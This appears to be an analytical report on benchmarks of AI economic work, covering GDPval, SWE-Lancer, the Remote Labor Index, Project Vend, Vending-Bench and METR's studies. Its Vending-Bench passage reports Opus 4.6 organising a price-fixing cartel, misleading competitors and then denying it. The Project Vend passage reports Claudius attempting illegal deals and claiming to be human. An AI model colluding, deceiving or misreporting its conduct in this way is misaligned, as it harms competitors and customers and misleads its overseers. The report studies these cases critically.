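GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. They tested only GPT-5 and used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the win rates don't match the main results. They also describe no human attempts at the shortened tasks. Professionals would probably do worse with vaguer requests too, at least if they couldn't ask questions. Still, part of GPT-5's score depended on detailed instructions that somebody in an office would have to write first.

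### Trying the model first

OpenAI says that frontier models complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. This counts only the model's running time and fees. Patwardhan and colleagues also made a more realistic estimate, in which an expert asks the model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

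Here w is the model's success rate, the chance that the draft is good enough. For GPT-5 it was 39%. The expert needs 404 minutes to do an average task alone and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, so it takes about 4.5 minutes. With these numbers, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The expert saves 44 minutes, which makes the work 1.12 times as fast. The same calculation in dollars gives a cost of about $307 per task instead of $361, a saving of $54.

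Each attempt with the model takes the expert 113.5 minutes, including the wait for the draft and 109 minutes to review it, so the model needs a success rate of at least 28% to save any time. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made the expert slower. The 100-fold speedup applies only if the expert doesn't check the drafts. Even a model that always succeeded would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast if the expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft.

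The researchers also estimated the time needed if the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. At a 39% success rate, this takes about two and a half attempts, or 291 minutes, and makes the work 1.39 times as fast. But that figure assumes that every task has the same 39% chance. If GPT-5 instead succeeded 68% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but the expert would need an average of 651 minutes per task, because each task in the harder half would take ten attempts on average. A sensible expert would give up on those tasks much sooner, so the actual saving depends on how well the expert can tell which tasks are not worth retrying.

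Some other assumptions are unfavourable to the model. The estimate assumes the expert throws away a failed draft instead of repairing it, although many of GPT-5's losing drafts were usable. The review times come from graders seeing the task for the first time, while a professional would already know what they had asked for. The estimate also leaves out the time a supervisor would spend checking a human's work.

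Other assumptions are too generous. The calculation assumes the expert always recognises a bad draft, but the graders whose judgements produced the success rate had a human version to compare it with. The estimate also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or just under 2% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, a category for mistakes such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Saving $54 per task adds up to $5,400 over a hundred tasks, and one missed mistake could easily cost more.

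This analysis combines separate measurements of experts and models to give a plausible estimate of what an expert might save by using GPT-5's drafts. The estimate is uncertain because no professional worked with those drafts in the analysis.

### Why 74% is not 74% of a job

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is a share of comparisons. Converting it to a share of a job would require knowing how much of the job consists of tasks like those in GDPval, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

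Suppose an occupation only just qualified for GDPval, with digital tasks making up 60% of the weighted total. An AI that matched the expert on 74% of those would cover roughly 44% of the occupation's tasks. Even this is too high, because GDPval also leaves out many digital tasks, including those that require extensive unwritten knowledge, personal information, a company's own software or communication with other people. For example, it doesn't test the digital work a nurse does when updating a patient's record and then messaging the doctor about it.

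A model that succeeds on 74% of tasks saves less than 74% of the time, because the expert doesn't know in advance which drafts will be bad, so someone qualified has to check them all. With GPT-5's timings and a success rate of 74%, the formula above gives 219 minutes per task instead of 404, a saving of 46%. This saving applies only to the part of the job that resembles GDPval.

A job also involves deciding which tasks to do. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval tasks start after that decision, with the request already written. RLI also provides complete written instructions, but its tasks are whole projects, which is one reason its scores are so much lower.

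Patwardhan and colleagues warn that people could misuse the results to make "premature claims about job replacement". For example, an AI might write a better reservations manual than the golf-club concierge would, but the club would still need someone to notice when a change to the booking software makes the manual out of date, and to find a room for a member whose reservation has gone missing.

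## What do an agent's earnings show?

RLI's automation rate would count a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation as one project each. Adding up the prices of completed projects gives more weight to the more expensive ones, but readers can easily mistake the dollar total for income.

### SWE-Lancer

OpenAI researchers published SWE-Lancer in February 2025 under the subtitle "Can frontier LLMs [large language models] earn $1 million from real-world freelance software engineering?" Human freelancers had already received the $1 million for doing the work. The benchmark has two kinds of task, and money means something different in each.

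In a coding task, the agent receives the program's code from before the problem was fixed, and a description of what is wrong and what should happen instead. According to OpenAI's system card for its April 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, the graders apply the agent's changes and run end-to-end tests, which operate the program through a web browser much like a user. Professional engineers wrote these tests by hand, and reviewers checked each set three times. The agent can't see the tests while it works.

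In a management task, the agent picks one of several proposals for solving a problem, and succeeds if the original manager picked the same one. It can therefore earn money by guessing. With four proposals, random picks would be right a quarter of the time, whereas random changes to a program would almost never pass the tests.

OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 solved 20% of the coding tasks and 44% of the management tasks on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a part of the benchmark then worth $500,800. It credited the model with $41,625 for the coding and $144,500 for the management, together 37% of the available money. OpenAI values each task at the payout to the freelancer who completed it. For a management task, that was presumably the fee for writing the fix, so the model got full credit for choosing a solution that somebody else had to build.

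Some models also earned less for trivial reasons. The o4-mini models did badly on management tasks because they didn't submit their choice in the required format, and OpenAI thought better elicitation might fix this.

Even among coding tasks, the model that solves the most doesn't necessarily earn the most. A test version of o3 that could browse the web and didn't refuse requests had the best success rate, at 55%, but earned $76,250. The version of o3 that OpenAI was preparing to launch earned $86,100 without browsing. It can't have solved more tasks, so the ones it solved must have been worth more on average.

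| Published | Model | Coding tasks solved | Credited for coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 20% | $41,625 |
| | Deep research (OpenAI's research agent) | 46% | not given |
| April 2025, corrected in July | o3, test version with browsing | 55% | $76,250 |
| | o3, launch candidate without browsing | not given | $86,100 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | not given | $112,000 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | not given |
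| | GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.0% | not given |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.4% | not given |

The February 2025 dollar figures aren't comparable with the later ones because OpenAI released a new version of the benchmark in July 2025. The new version fixed several faults that affected the dollar totals. It also no longer needed an internet connection, which had been a main cause of variation between runs. The Diamond set in the corrected o3 results is worth $453,800.

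The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported earnings of $112,000 for GPT-5. Six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported a score of 81.4%, about four times GPT-4.5's rate on coding tasks. The later post gives no dollar figure, so it's unclear whether the roughly one-fifth of tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex failed were the highest-paying ones.

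OpenAI seems to have stopped reporting SWE-Lancer after that. It had listed the benchmark as a test of model autonomy in February 2025 and of AI self-improvement in April, but the self-improvement tests in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex don't include it. The coding results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, from March 2026, cover two other benchmarks but not SWE-Lancer. With scores above 80%, the coding tasks probably no longer separated new models well.

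### Dollars earned on RLI

RLI's version of the score covers a much wider range of work. An agent that completed every project would earn $143,991. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects, but Mazeika and colleagues credited it with $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. The project counts, shares and averages below are calculated from their results.

| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Share of the money | Average per completed project |
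|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5 (desktop) | 2 | $858 | 0.6% | $429 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Weighting projects by price changes how the agents rank. Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 on the command line but earned $322 less. On the desktop, GPT-5 earned as much from two projects as Grok 4 did from five.

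Manus's share of the money is low, at 1.2%, because a few very large commissions make up so much of the total. The largest, at $22,500, accounts for nearly 16% of it. Six projects picked at random would usually include none of these commissions and would also earn less than 2.5% of the money. Manus's low share doesn't quite show that agents could only do low-priced work, since its six projects earned more than the $1,200 that six projects at the median price of $200 would have brought in.

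If Manus had also completed that one project, its automation rate would have risen from 2.5% to 2.9%, and its earnings from $1,720 to $24,220. Because one more success can increase earnings fourteenfold, they are not much use for ranking agents that complete only a handful of projects. Missing prices also distort earnings slightly, since completing a project without a price presumably adds nothing.

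Dollars earned should become more informative as agents complete more projects, but the Center for AI Safety did not report earnings with its July 2026 results. Fable 5 completed 38 projects in those runs. If its completion rate was the same at every price, it would have earned about $23,000, roughly the value of the largest commission alone. Without the actual figure, nobody outside the project can tell whether Fable 5 completed any of the large commissions.

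### Autoflation

Dollars earned values the work at the human's price and ignores what the agent cost. RLI has another measure, autoflation, that includes the agent's cost. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the 240 projects falls if, for each project, a buyer uses the cheapest producer whose work is acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues compare it to a price index, which tracks what a fixed basket of goods costs over time. The formula is

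autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human costs)

The lowest acceptable cost of a project is the freelancer's price or the cost of the cheapest agent that completed it, whichever is lower. The formula sets a failed agent's cost to infinity, so that agent is never the cheapest option.

Here is an invented example with three projects and two agents:

| Project | Freelancer | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest acceptable |
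|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5 | $8 | $5 |
| Animation | $300 | fails | $40 | $40 |
| Floor plan | $600 | fails | fails | $600 |
| Total | $1,000 | | | $645 |

Autoflation is 1 − 645/1,000, or 35.5%. Agent B completed two of the three projects, an automation rate of 67%, and earned $400 of the $1,000. The buyer saves less than $400 because the agents' successful attempts also cost money.

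Suppose Agent B had also completed the floor plan, but at a cost of $700. Its automation rate would rise to 100% and its dollars earned to $1,000, but autoflation would stay at 35.5% because the freelancer would still be cheaper. Of these scores, only autoflation would show that an agent's good work costs too much.

But autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts. In the example, the buyer already knows to send the logo to Agent A, the animation to Agent B and the floor plan to the freelancer. A buyer who didn't know this might try both agents on everything. If Agent A spent $20 failing at the animation and $30 failing at the floor plan, and Agent B spent $50 failing at the floor plan, all six attempts would cost $153. With the freelancer's $600 for the floor plan, the buyer would pay $753, and the saving would shrink from 35.5% to 24.7%. The cost of checking all six deliverables would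 reduce it further.

This omission matters most when agents usually fail, as they did at launch. Mazeika and colleagues show autoflation only in a chart and describe it as close to the floor, but an upper limit can be calculated from the agents' earnings. The earnings in the table of launch results add up to $6,626, or 4.6% of the projects' total value. Autoflation from those results could not have been higher than 4.6%, even if no two agents had completed the same project and all their work had been free.

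Autoflation also can't fall as the researchers add new agents, because a worse or more expensive agent never replaces the cheapest producer. It therefore reflects the combined results of all the tested agents, and a company that buys only one of them can expect to save less.

### Would the agent make a profit?

Profit also depends on the cost of failed attempts. In the July 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and at $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token (the fragments of text that developers bill for).

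Suppose someone sets Fable 5 to work on freelance projects at the median price of $200, and clients pay only if they accept the result. At its success rate of 15.8%, the expected income from each attempt is

0.158 × $200 = $31.60

If every attempt used the full $150, the operator would lose about $118 per attempt. To break even, the operator would need a success rate of 75% at that cost, or 25% at $50 per attempt.

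Fable 5 might not lose money in practice, because the Center set the caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them. The Center hasn't published what the runs cost on average. If the average was below $31.60, the operator would make a profit even at the median price.

The median is also a pessimistic choice for someone who takes on every project, because total income depends on the mean price, which is $632.60. If Fable 5's chance of success is unrelated to price, it would earn about $100 per attempt, enough to cover an average cost of $50 but not $150. Price plausibly has little effect on the chance of success, since expensive projects tend to be long and agents did no worse on long ones.

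In the launch results, Manus earned $1,720 over 240 projects, or $7.17 per attempt. Multiplying its success rate by the median project price predicts $5 per attempt, while using the mean price predicts about $16, so the median was closer. Manus had only six successes, though, so a single large project could have made the mean closer.

The rule that clients pay only for accepted work is a simplification too. A real client might pay something up front, ask for changes or leave a bad review. A freelancer who failed five projects out of six would soon have trouble finding more. Somebody also has to find the clients, and should probably check the work before sending it. The caps seem to cover only the fees for the model, although the Center also provided a graphics processor for projects that needed one.

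An operator can choose which jobs to accept. When RLI launched, the agents' successes were mostly in a few kinds of work, such as editing audio, making logos and writing code for interactive charts. An operator who took only those jobs might have a much higher success rate than 15.8%. The profit would then depend partly on the operator's skill in choosing jobs, which RLI doesn't measure.

The same results can be a saving by one measure and a loss by another. Suppose an agent attempts 100 projects priced at $200 each, succeeds on 16, and costs an assumed $100 per attempt. Autoflation is 8%, because each of the 16 successes costs $100 less than the freelancer would have charged. But an operator whose clients pay only for accepted work would take in $3,200 and spend $10,000.

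### Project Vend, a shop with real money

Clients don't pay the agents in SWE-Lancer or RLI. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop sold real goods to paying customers.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes part of Claudius's instructions. According to these, the model owned a vending machine, had the task of "generat[ing] profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could keep notes, search the web and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service.

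The first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an account in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The shop consisted of a small fridge that an employee had brought from home, an office-supplies tray for goods that didn't need cooling, and an iPad for placing orders. Nothing was locked, so customers helped themselves and paid through a mobile payment service. Claudius had no way to tell if anyone was stealing.

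Claudius chose what to sell and set the prices, but it had a good deal of human help. The researchers didn't let it deal with suppliers directly, so it looked for products online and people placed the orders. This precaution also prevented some of its worst mistakes. Vedomosti considers it justified because Claudius several times tried to make deals that would have been illegal in the United States.

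The shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost money. Employees persuaded Claudius to stock tungsten cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) also describes a "strange identity crisis" in which Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Vedomosti reports that Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run an office shop.

Claudius sold the cubes at a loss partly because of poor judgement and partly because it had no inventory system for looking up what an item had cost. The researchers added one in the second phase. A human shopkeeper without records might also have sold things at a loss, but probably wouldn't have been teased into it.

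In the second phase, the researchers used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave Claudius better tools, and opened shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable. More precisely, Anthropic found that weeks with a negative profit margin across all locations combined largely disappeared as the phase went on.

This is better evidence of earning than any notional score, because customers really paid. But it's hard to know what produced the improvement. Anthropic kept changing the set-up, with no clear division between the phases, and introduced newer models, better software and additional shops during the same period. A positive margin is also a full profit only if the accounts include the fees for running the model and the hours people spent helping it.

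The customers were also unusual. Most worked in the offices where the shops stood, and at least some treated the shop as a game. That could have helped sales of novelties, but it also led to attempts at manipulation that a normal snack machine never faces. The Decoder reports that in the second phase Claudius could still be manipulated, still made legal errors, and tended to be too friendly for business.

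A trial outside Anthropic went much worse. In December 2025, Anthropic and *The Wall Street Journal* put a kiosk in the newspaper's offices. One agent ran the kiosk and another acted as chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists had talked the agent into giving away the console, the fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

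The newsroom had good reason to look for weaknesses, so this result is probably worse than an ordinary shop's would be. But anyone selling to the public will have some customers who want things for free, and an agent with no manager to step in can lose all its money to a few of them. An agent could do excellent work on SWE-Lancer, GDPval and RLI, where it never deals with a client, and still let a customer persuade it to give up its fee.

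### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs also tests agents in simulations, where the customers, suppliers and money are imaginary. These tests are cheaper to repeat than running a real shop, and every model faces the same conditions, but their results can be misleading. Andon Labs published a simulation of a vending-machine business in February 2025, with results that Vedomosti calls encouraging, but the real shop that opened the next month lost money.

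A later simulation, Vending-Bench 2, includes some of the problems that arose with the real machines. Suppliers may try to overcharge, deliveries can arrive late, and reliable suppliers can go out of business. Claude Opus 4.6 began with a simulated $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average across five runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much. In one run, it paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

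In a separate competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3, steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers, and later denied doing so. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States and many other countries, so a real shop might lose these profits to fines. The final balance doesn't show whether an agent found cheaper stock or cheated its competitors, so an evaluator has to read the record of the run to find out.

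## Why do agents with high benchmark scores fail most whole projects?

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat human experts in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. Three months later, the Center for AI Safety reported that the same model completed 6.25% of the RLI projects. People judged the finished work in both cases, so automatic grading errors can't explain the difference.

A third benchmark, Mercor's APEX-Agents, helps to separate the possible reasons. It tests the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) describe how teams of these professionals spent five to ten days on an invented client project, with one member playing the client. The teams sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks. They then wrote tasks that an agent could solve with the resulting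 files. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in its annual accounts. The subject matter resembles GDPval's, but each project comes with an average of 166 files, many of them irrelevant to the task.

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the same 480 tasks, and Brand and Burnham give a score for Opus 4.6. The table shows these results alongside RLI, GDPval and two coding benchmarks, SWE-Lancer and DeepSWE. The DeepSWE scores are from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra.

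| Model | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% (October 2025) | 18.3% | 39% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% (by July 2026) | 23.0% | 71% | 74.6% (SWE-Lancer) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% (February 2026) | 30% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (July 2026) | 28.3% | 84.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% (July 2026) | 30.0% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (July 2026) | – | – | 69.9% (DeepSWE) |
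| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% (November 2026) | – | – | 74.1% (DeepSWE) |

GPT-5.2 has a score in every column, and its scores range from 2.5% to 74.6%. Its settings differed between tests, and weak scaffolds probably lowered the early RLI scores. But GPT-5.5 still scored almost 79 points lower on RLI than on GDPval, even with the longer time limit of the 2026 runs and access to more than 30 professional programs.

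### Longer projects

RLI projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, compared with about seven hours for a GDPval task and two for an APEX-Agents task. This difference is not enough to conclude that agents fail RLI projects because the projects are long.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, uses this idea in one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

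To find the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks of known length and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of one hour and b set to 1 for illustration, an agent would have an 8% chance of completing the median RLI project, which takes a human 11.5 hours. If the curve applied to RLI, task length would be enough to explain the low scores.

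Task length doesn't seem to explain the failures. Models score far higher on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval's tasks take more than three times as long.

The stronger evidence comes from RLI itself. In July 2026 the Center grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancer and compared each model's success rate across the groups. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. If length were the main obstacle, agents should have done much better on the short projects.

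The time horizon is also meaningless when a model's success rate barely changes with project length. Suppose a model completes 15.8% of one-hour projects. If it completed 13% of ten-hour projects, the fitted curve would put its 50% time horizon at less than a thousandth of a second. If it completed 19% of them instead, the curve would reach 50% at roughly 30 million hours. This small difference in results produces very different horizons, and neither describes what the model can do.

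The time a project takes a person seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. The Center notes that current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that multimedia work contains many fiddly details that people need time to get right. An arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments, for example, took 30 hours. Whether a computer can skip much of that work depends on the job.

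The Center accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in specific fields such as coding, and GDPval's win rates also fell as its tasks got longer. The same may be true within each kind of work in RLI. Longer CAD projects and longer games could each be harder than shorter ones, while the differences between CAD and games could hide this pattern in the combined results. The Center's analysis doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the kind of work.

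The July result is also less precise than a flat line suggests, because only about 200 of the projects have recorded hours. If Fable 5 passed 15.8% of those, it passed about 32, or 16 each in the shorter and longer halves. The margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about ten percentage points, so the pass rate could still fall moderately with length, such as from 19% to 12%. But given these data, it is very unlikely that length explains why Fable 5 failed 84% of the projects.

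A time horizon measured on software therefore can't be applied to freelance work in general. A model with a ten-hour horizon in coding might fail a one-hour music transcription every time but finish a forty-hour illustration job.

### Different kinds of work

Agents are better at text and code than at pictures, sound and video, and the benchmarks contain very different amounts of each. Brand and Burnham expect models to reach the maximum score on RLI later than on the other two benchmarks, partly because AI models are generally weaker on multimedia than on text. Most GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets and similar office files. In APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks need only a written reply.

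The missing writing projects also lowered RLI's scores. Mazeika and colleagues excluded three of Upwork's four writing categories (content writing, business writing and marketing copy), and the final set contains nothing from the fourth, editing and proofreading. They excluded whole categories, not individual projects that an agent had solved.

Leaving out writing projects can't account for most of the gap between RLI and GDPval scores. When RLI launched, its best agent scored 2.5%, while the best model on GDPval scored 47.6%. Even if RLI had included writing projects and the agent had passed every one, they would have had to make up 46% of the enlarged set to bring its score up to 47.6%.

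The early successes fit the idea that subject matter is important. Manus passed a project for two Halloween-themed Facebook advertisements, which an image generator can largely produce, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed one that needed only the code for an interactive web chart. Agents also succeeded at multimedia projects, such as separating vocals from a backing track and making sound effects for a retro video game, so the divide isn't simply between text and everything else. Existing tools could do most of the work on these projects in a few steps, whereas the earbuds job required the agent to build 3D models and then animate them.

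But scores also drop sharply between benchmarks of office work. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 23% on APEX-Agents, which did not require it to make videos or 3D models. Part of this drop is because Mercor's experts could test drafts of the APEX-Agents tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then make them harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of normal work. APEX-Agents also requires the agent to find the right files among many wrong ones and to satisfy every item on a checklist.

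Doing well on a test of one skill doesn't guarantee that an agent can finish a project either. On BenchCAD, a benchmark for computer-aided design, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% and Fable 5 scored 67.5% on a modified version. Both models failed about four in five or more RLI projects, though CAD is one of the largest categories. They may have passed many CAD projects and failed nearly everything else, but we can't check because the RLI paper and the Center's July analysis give no success rates by category.

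AI does worse with vague instructions, as OpenAI found when it shortened GDPval's prompts. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on AI economics, proposed another difference between the benchmarks, arguing that GDPval's detailed instructions favour AI, while RLI uses the vague descriptions that freelancers get. But RLI's reviewers made sure that its briefs were complete. The brief for Mega Merge, a web game in which players combine falling objects, specifies a file size under 5 MB, a preview of the next object, and separate sounds for dropping and merging, but it can't specify how good the game has to look.

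### Many requirements at once

An agent can also fail the Mega Merge brief in many separate ways. A client won't pay for a game that looks good and runs smoothly but doesn't work on a phone.

Suppose a project has 20 requirements, and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20), so an agent can be very good at the parts of a job and still fail most jobs. At 98% per requirement, it meets all 20 67% of the time.

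The same calculation shows how a small improvement on individual requirements could produce a large rise in the score. With 20 independent requirements per project, Manus's original 2.5% would correspond to meeting each requirement 83% of the time, Fable 5's 15.8% to 91%, and the 41.3% that Fable 5.2 reached in November 2026 to 96%. Real projects don't all have 20 requirements, so these percentages are only illustrations.

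Real requirements also aren't independent, which can raise or lower the share of projects an agent completes. Mistakes often have a common cause. An agent that builds a bad 3D model of the earbuds will probably spoil all five animations, and an agent that converts metres to feet incorrectly will get all six furniture plans wrong. If an agent's mistakes are concentrated in a few projects, it completes more of the others. In the extreme case, it could miss every requirement on 5% of projects and complete the other 95%.

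On the other hand, one requirement may be much harder than the rest. An agent that always meets the first 19 requirements and never the twentieth also meets 95% of them, but it completes no projects. An agent that meets 95% of requirements on average could therefore complete anywhere from 0% to 95% of projects.

Requirements can also conflict. Richer graphics make it harder to keep a game under 5 MB, and every extra drawing of an apartment has to agree with all the others. An agent that can meet each requirement separately might still be unable to meet them all together.

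APEX-Agents gives some evidence on this because it reports both the share of criteria an agent meets and the share of tasks it passes. Each task has between one and ten criteria, about four on average. An AI judge decides whether the agent met each one, and the agent passes the task only if it met them all. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task and passed 24.0% of the tasks. If every task had four criteria and the agent had met each one independently 39.5% of the time, it would have passed about 2% of the tasks. Tasks with only one or two criteria explain part of the difference, but the agent's successes were probably also concentrated in tasks whose criteria were all easy for it.

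Repeated attempts show a similar concentration. Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on every task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once and 13.4% all eight times. If it had the same 24% chance of passing every task, it would have passed 89% at least once and almost none all eight times. It failed all eight attempts on 63.3% of the tasks, so another attempt would not have fixed most of its failures.

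Scores drop by a similar amount when newer models have to get everything right. The scores below are from Mak and colleagues, who also used TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where agents use shared services and message AI-controlled coworkers. The agents in these runs worked through a command line.

| Model | Benchmark | Average score with partial credit | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
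| Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents | 48.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents | 44.6% | 28.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany | 69.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | TheAgentCompany | 67.1% | 47.7% |

The all-or-nothing rule lowers the score in each row by 16 to 19 points. Even after this substantial drop, each model completes far more tasks than it does on RLI. The drop on RLI could be larger, since the bathroom project alone calls for about thirty files and an APEX-Agents task usually calls for one answer. Nobody can calculate that drop from the published results, because RLI's evaluators judge the deliverable as a whole instead of marking individual requirements.

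GDPval doesn't give partial credit either, and one serious omission can lose a comparison. The lack of partial credit therefore explains little of the gap between GDPval and RLI. The gap exists mainly because fewer things can go wrong in a single document than in a set of thirty files.

### Agents' checks on their own work

A professional also makes mistakes along the way, but usually notices the worst of them before sending the files. RLI's agents often didn't. Mazeika and colleagues sorted evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations in 2025 into four kinds of fault:

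| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds where the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, or files in an unusable format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The shares add up to 113.7% because one deliverable can have several faults. Between 36% and 53% of the deliverables were incomplete or contained corrupted files, depending on how often the two faults occurred together. The agent could have caught these faults by opening its files and comparing them with the list in the brief, which requires no taste in design.

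Better checking would improve poor-quality work only if the agent also had the skill to fix the faults it found. An agent may recognise that its drawing looks childish and still be unable to draw a better one.

Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to verify and correct their work, especially in architecture, game development and web development. In these fields, the agent has to look around a building from several angles or play the game, because it can't check the result by reading a file.

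Telling an agent to check its work isn't enough. In the original study, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take screenshots of its files and make sure they were good. It completed 2.1% of the projects, the same share as Grok 4, which had no such instruction. The two agents also used different models and tools, so the comparison is weak evidence, but the instruction didn't produce a large improvement on its own.

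The Center added a critic agent to its 2026 runs because, it says, agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, and the first agent revised until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. The Center reports that this improved results but gives no scores for the same models without the critic. The closest measurement comes from GDPval, where GPT-5 gained five points by looking at its documents before submitting them.

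A critic that misses the same flaws as the agent it checks will approve that agent's bad work. An AI agent that the Center used as a judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted. To discover the malformed 3D model behind GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for example, an agent would have to operate the 3D software well enough to inspect the model.

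The 2025 breakdown of faults probably no longer describes the best agents. An agent that submits a detailed ring with crude prongs, as Fable 5 did, is no longer failing by submitting empty files. Its remaining mistakes are harder to see, and it may take an expert to find them.

### Code that passes its tests

The automatic tests in coding benchmarks can show that a program does what it should, but not whether the people responsible for the code would accept it. RLI and GDPval avoid this weakness by using human evaluators. METR has examined the problem twice, using open-source projects whose maintainers review each proposed change before merging it into the main code.

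In the August 2025 study, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task had taken the human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the tests that came with the human solution 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. This is close to what a one-hour time horizon would predict for tasks averaging 1.3 hours.

METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's solutions in full, including four that had passed the tests. None was ready to merge. All four that had passed included too few tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other defects in code quality. One didn't do its main job correctly, but the tests hadn't caught the error. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time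 the original work had taken.

Four solutions are too few for a reliable percentage, and METR's staff judged them, not the maintainers. Both projects had unusually strict standards. A small company with a simple website might have accepted code that these projects wouldn't.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study that dealt with several of these problems. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to code.) Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 SWE-bench problems, produced by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written the code. Almost all the solutions they saw had passed the benchmark's tests.

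METR also included 47 human solutions that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much acceptance depends on the reviewer and the circumstances. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%.

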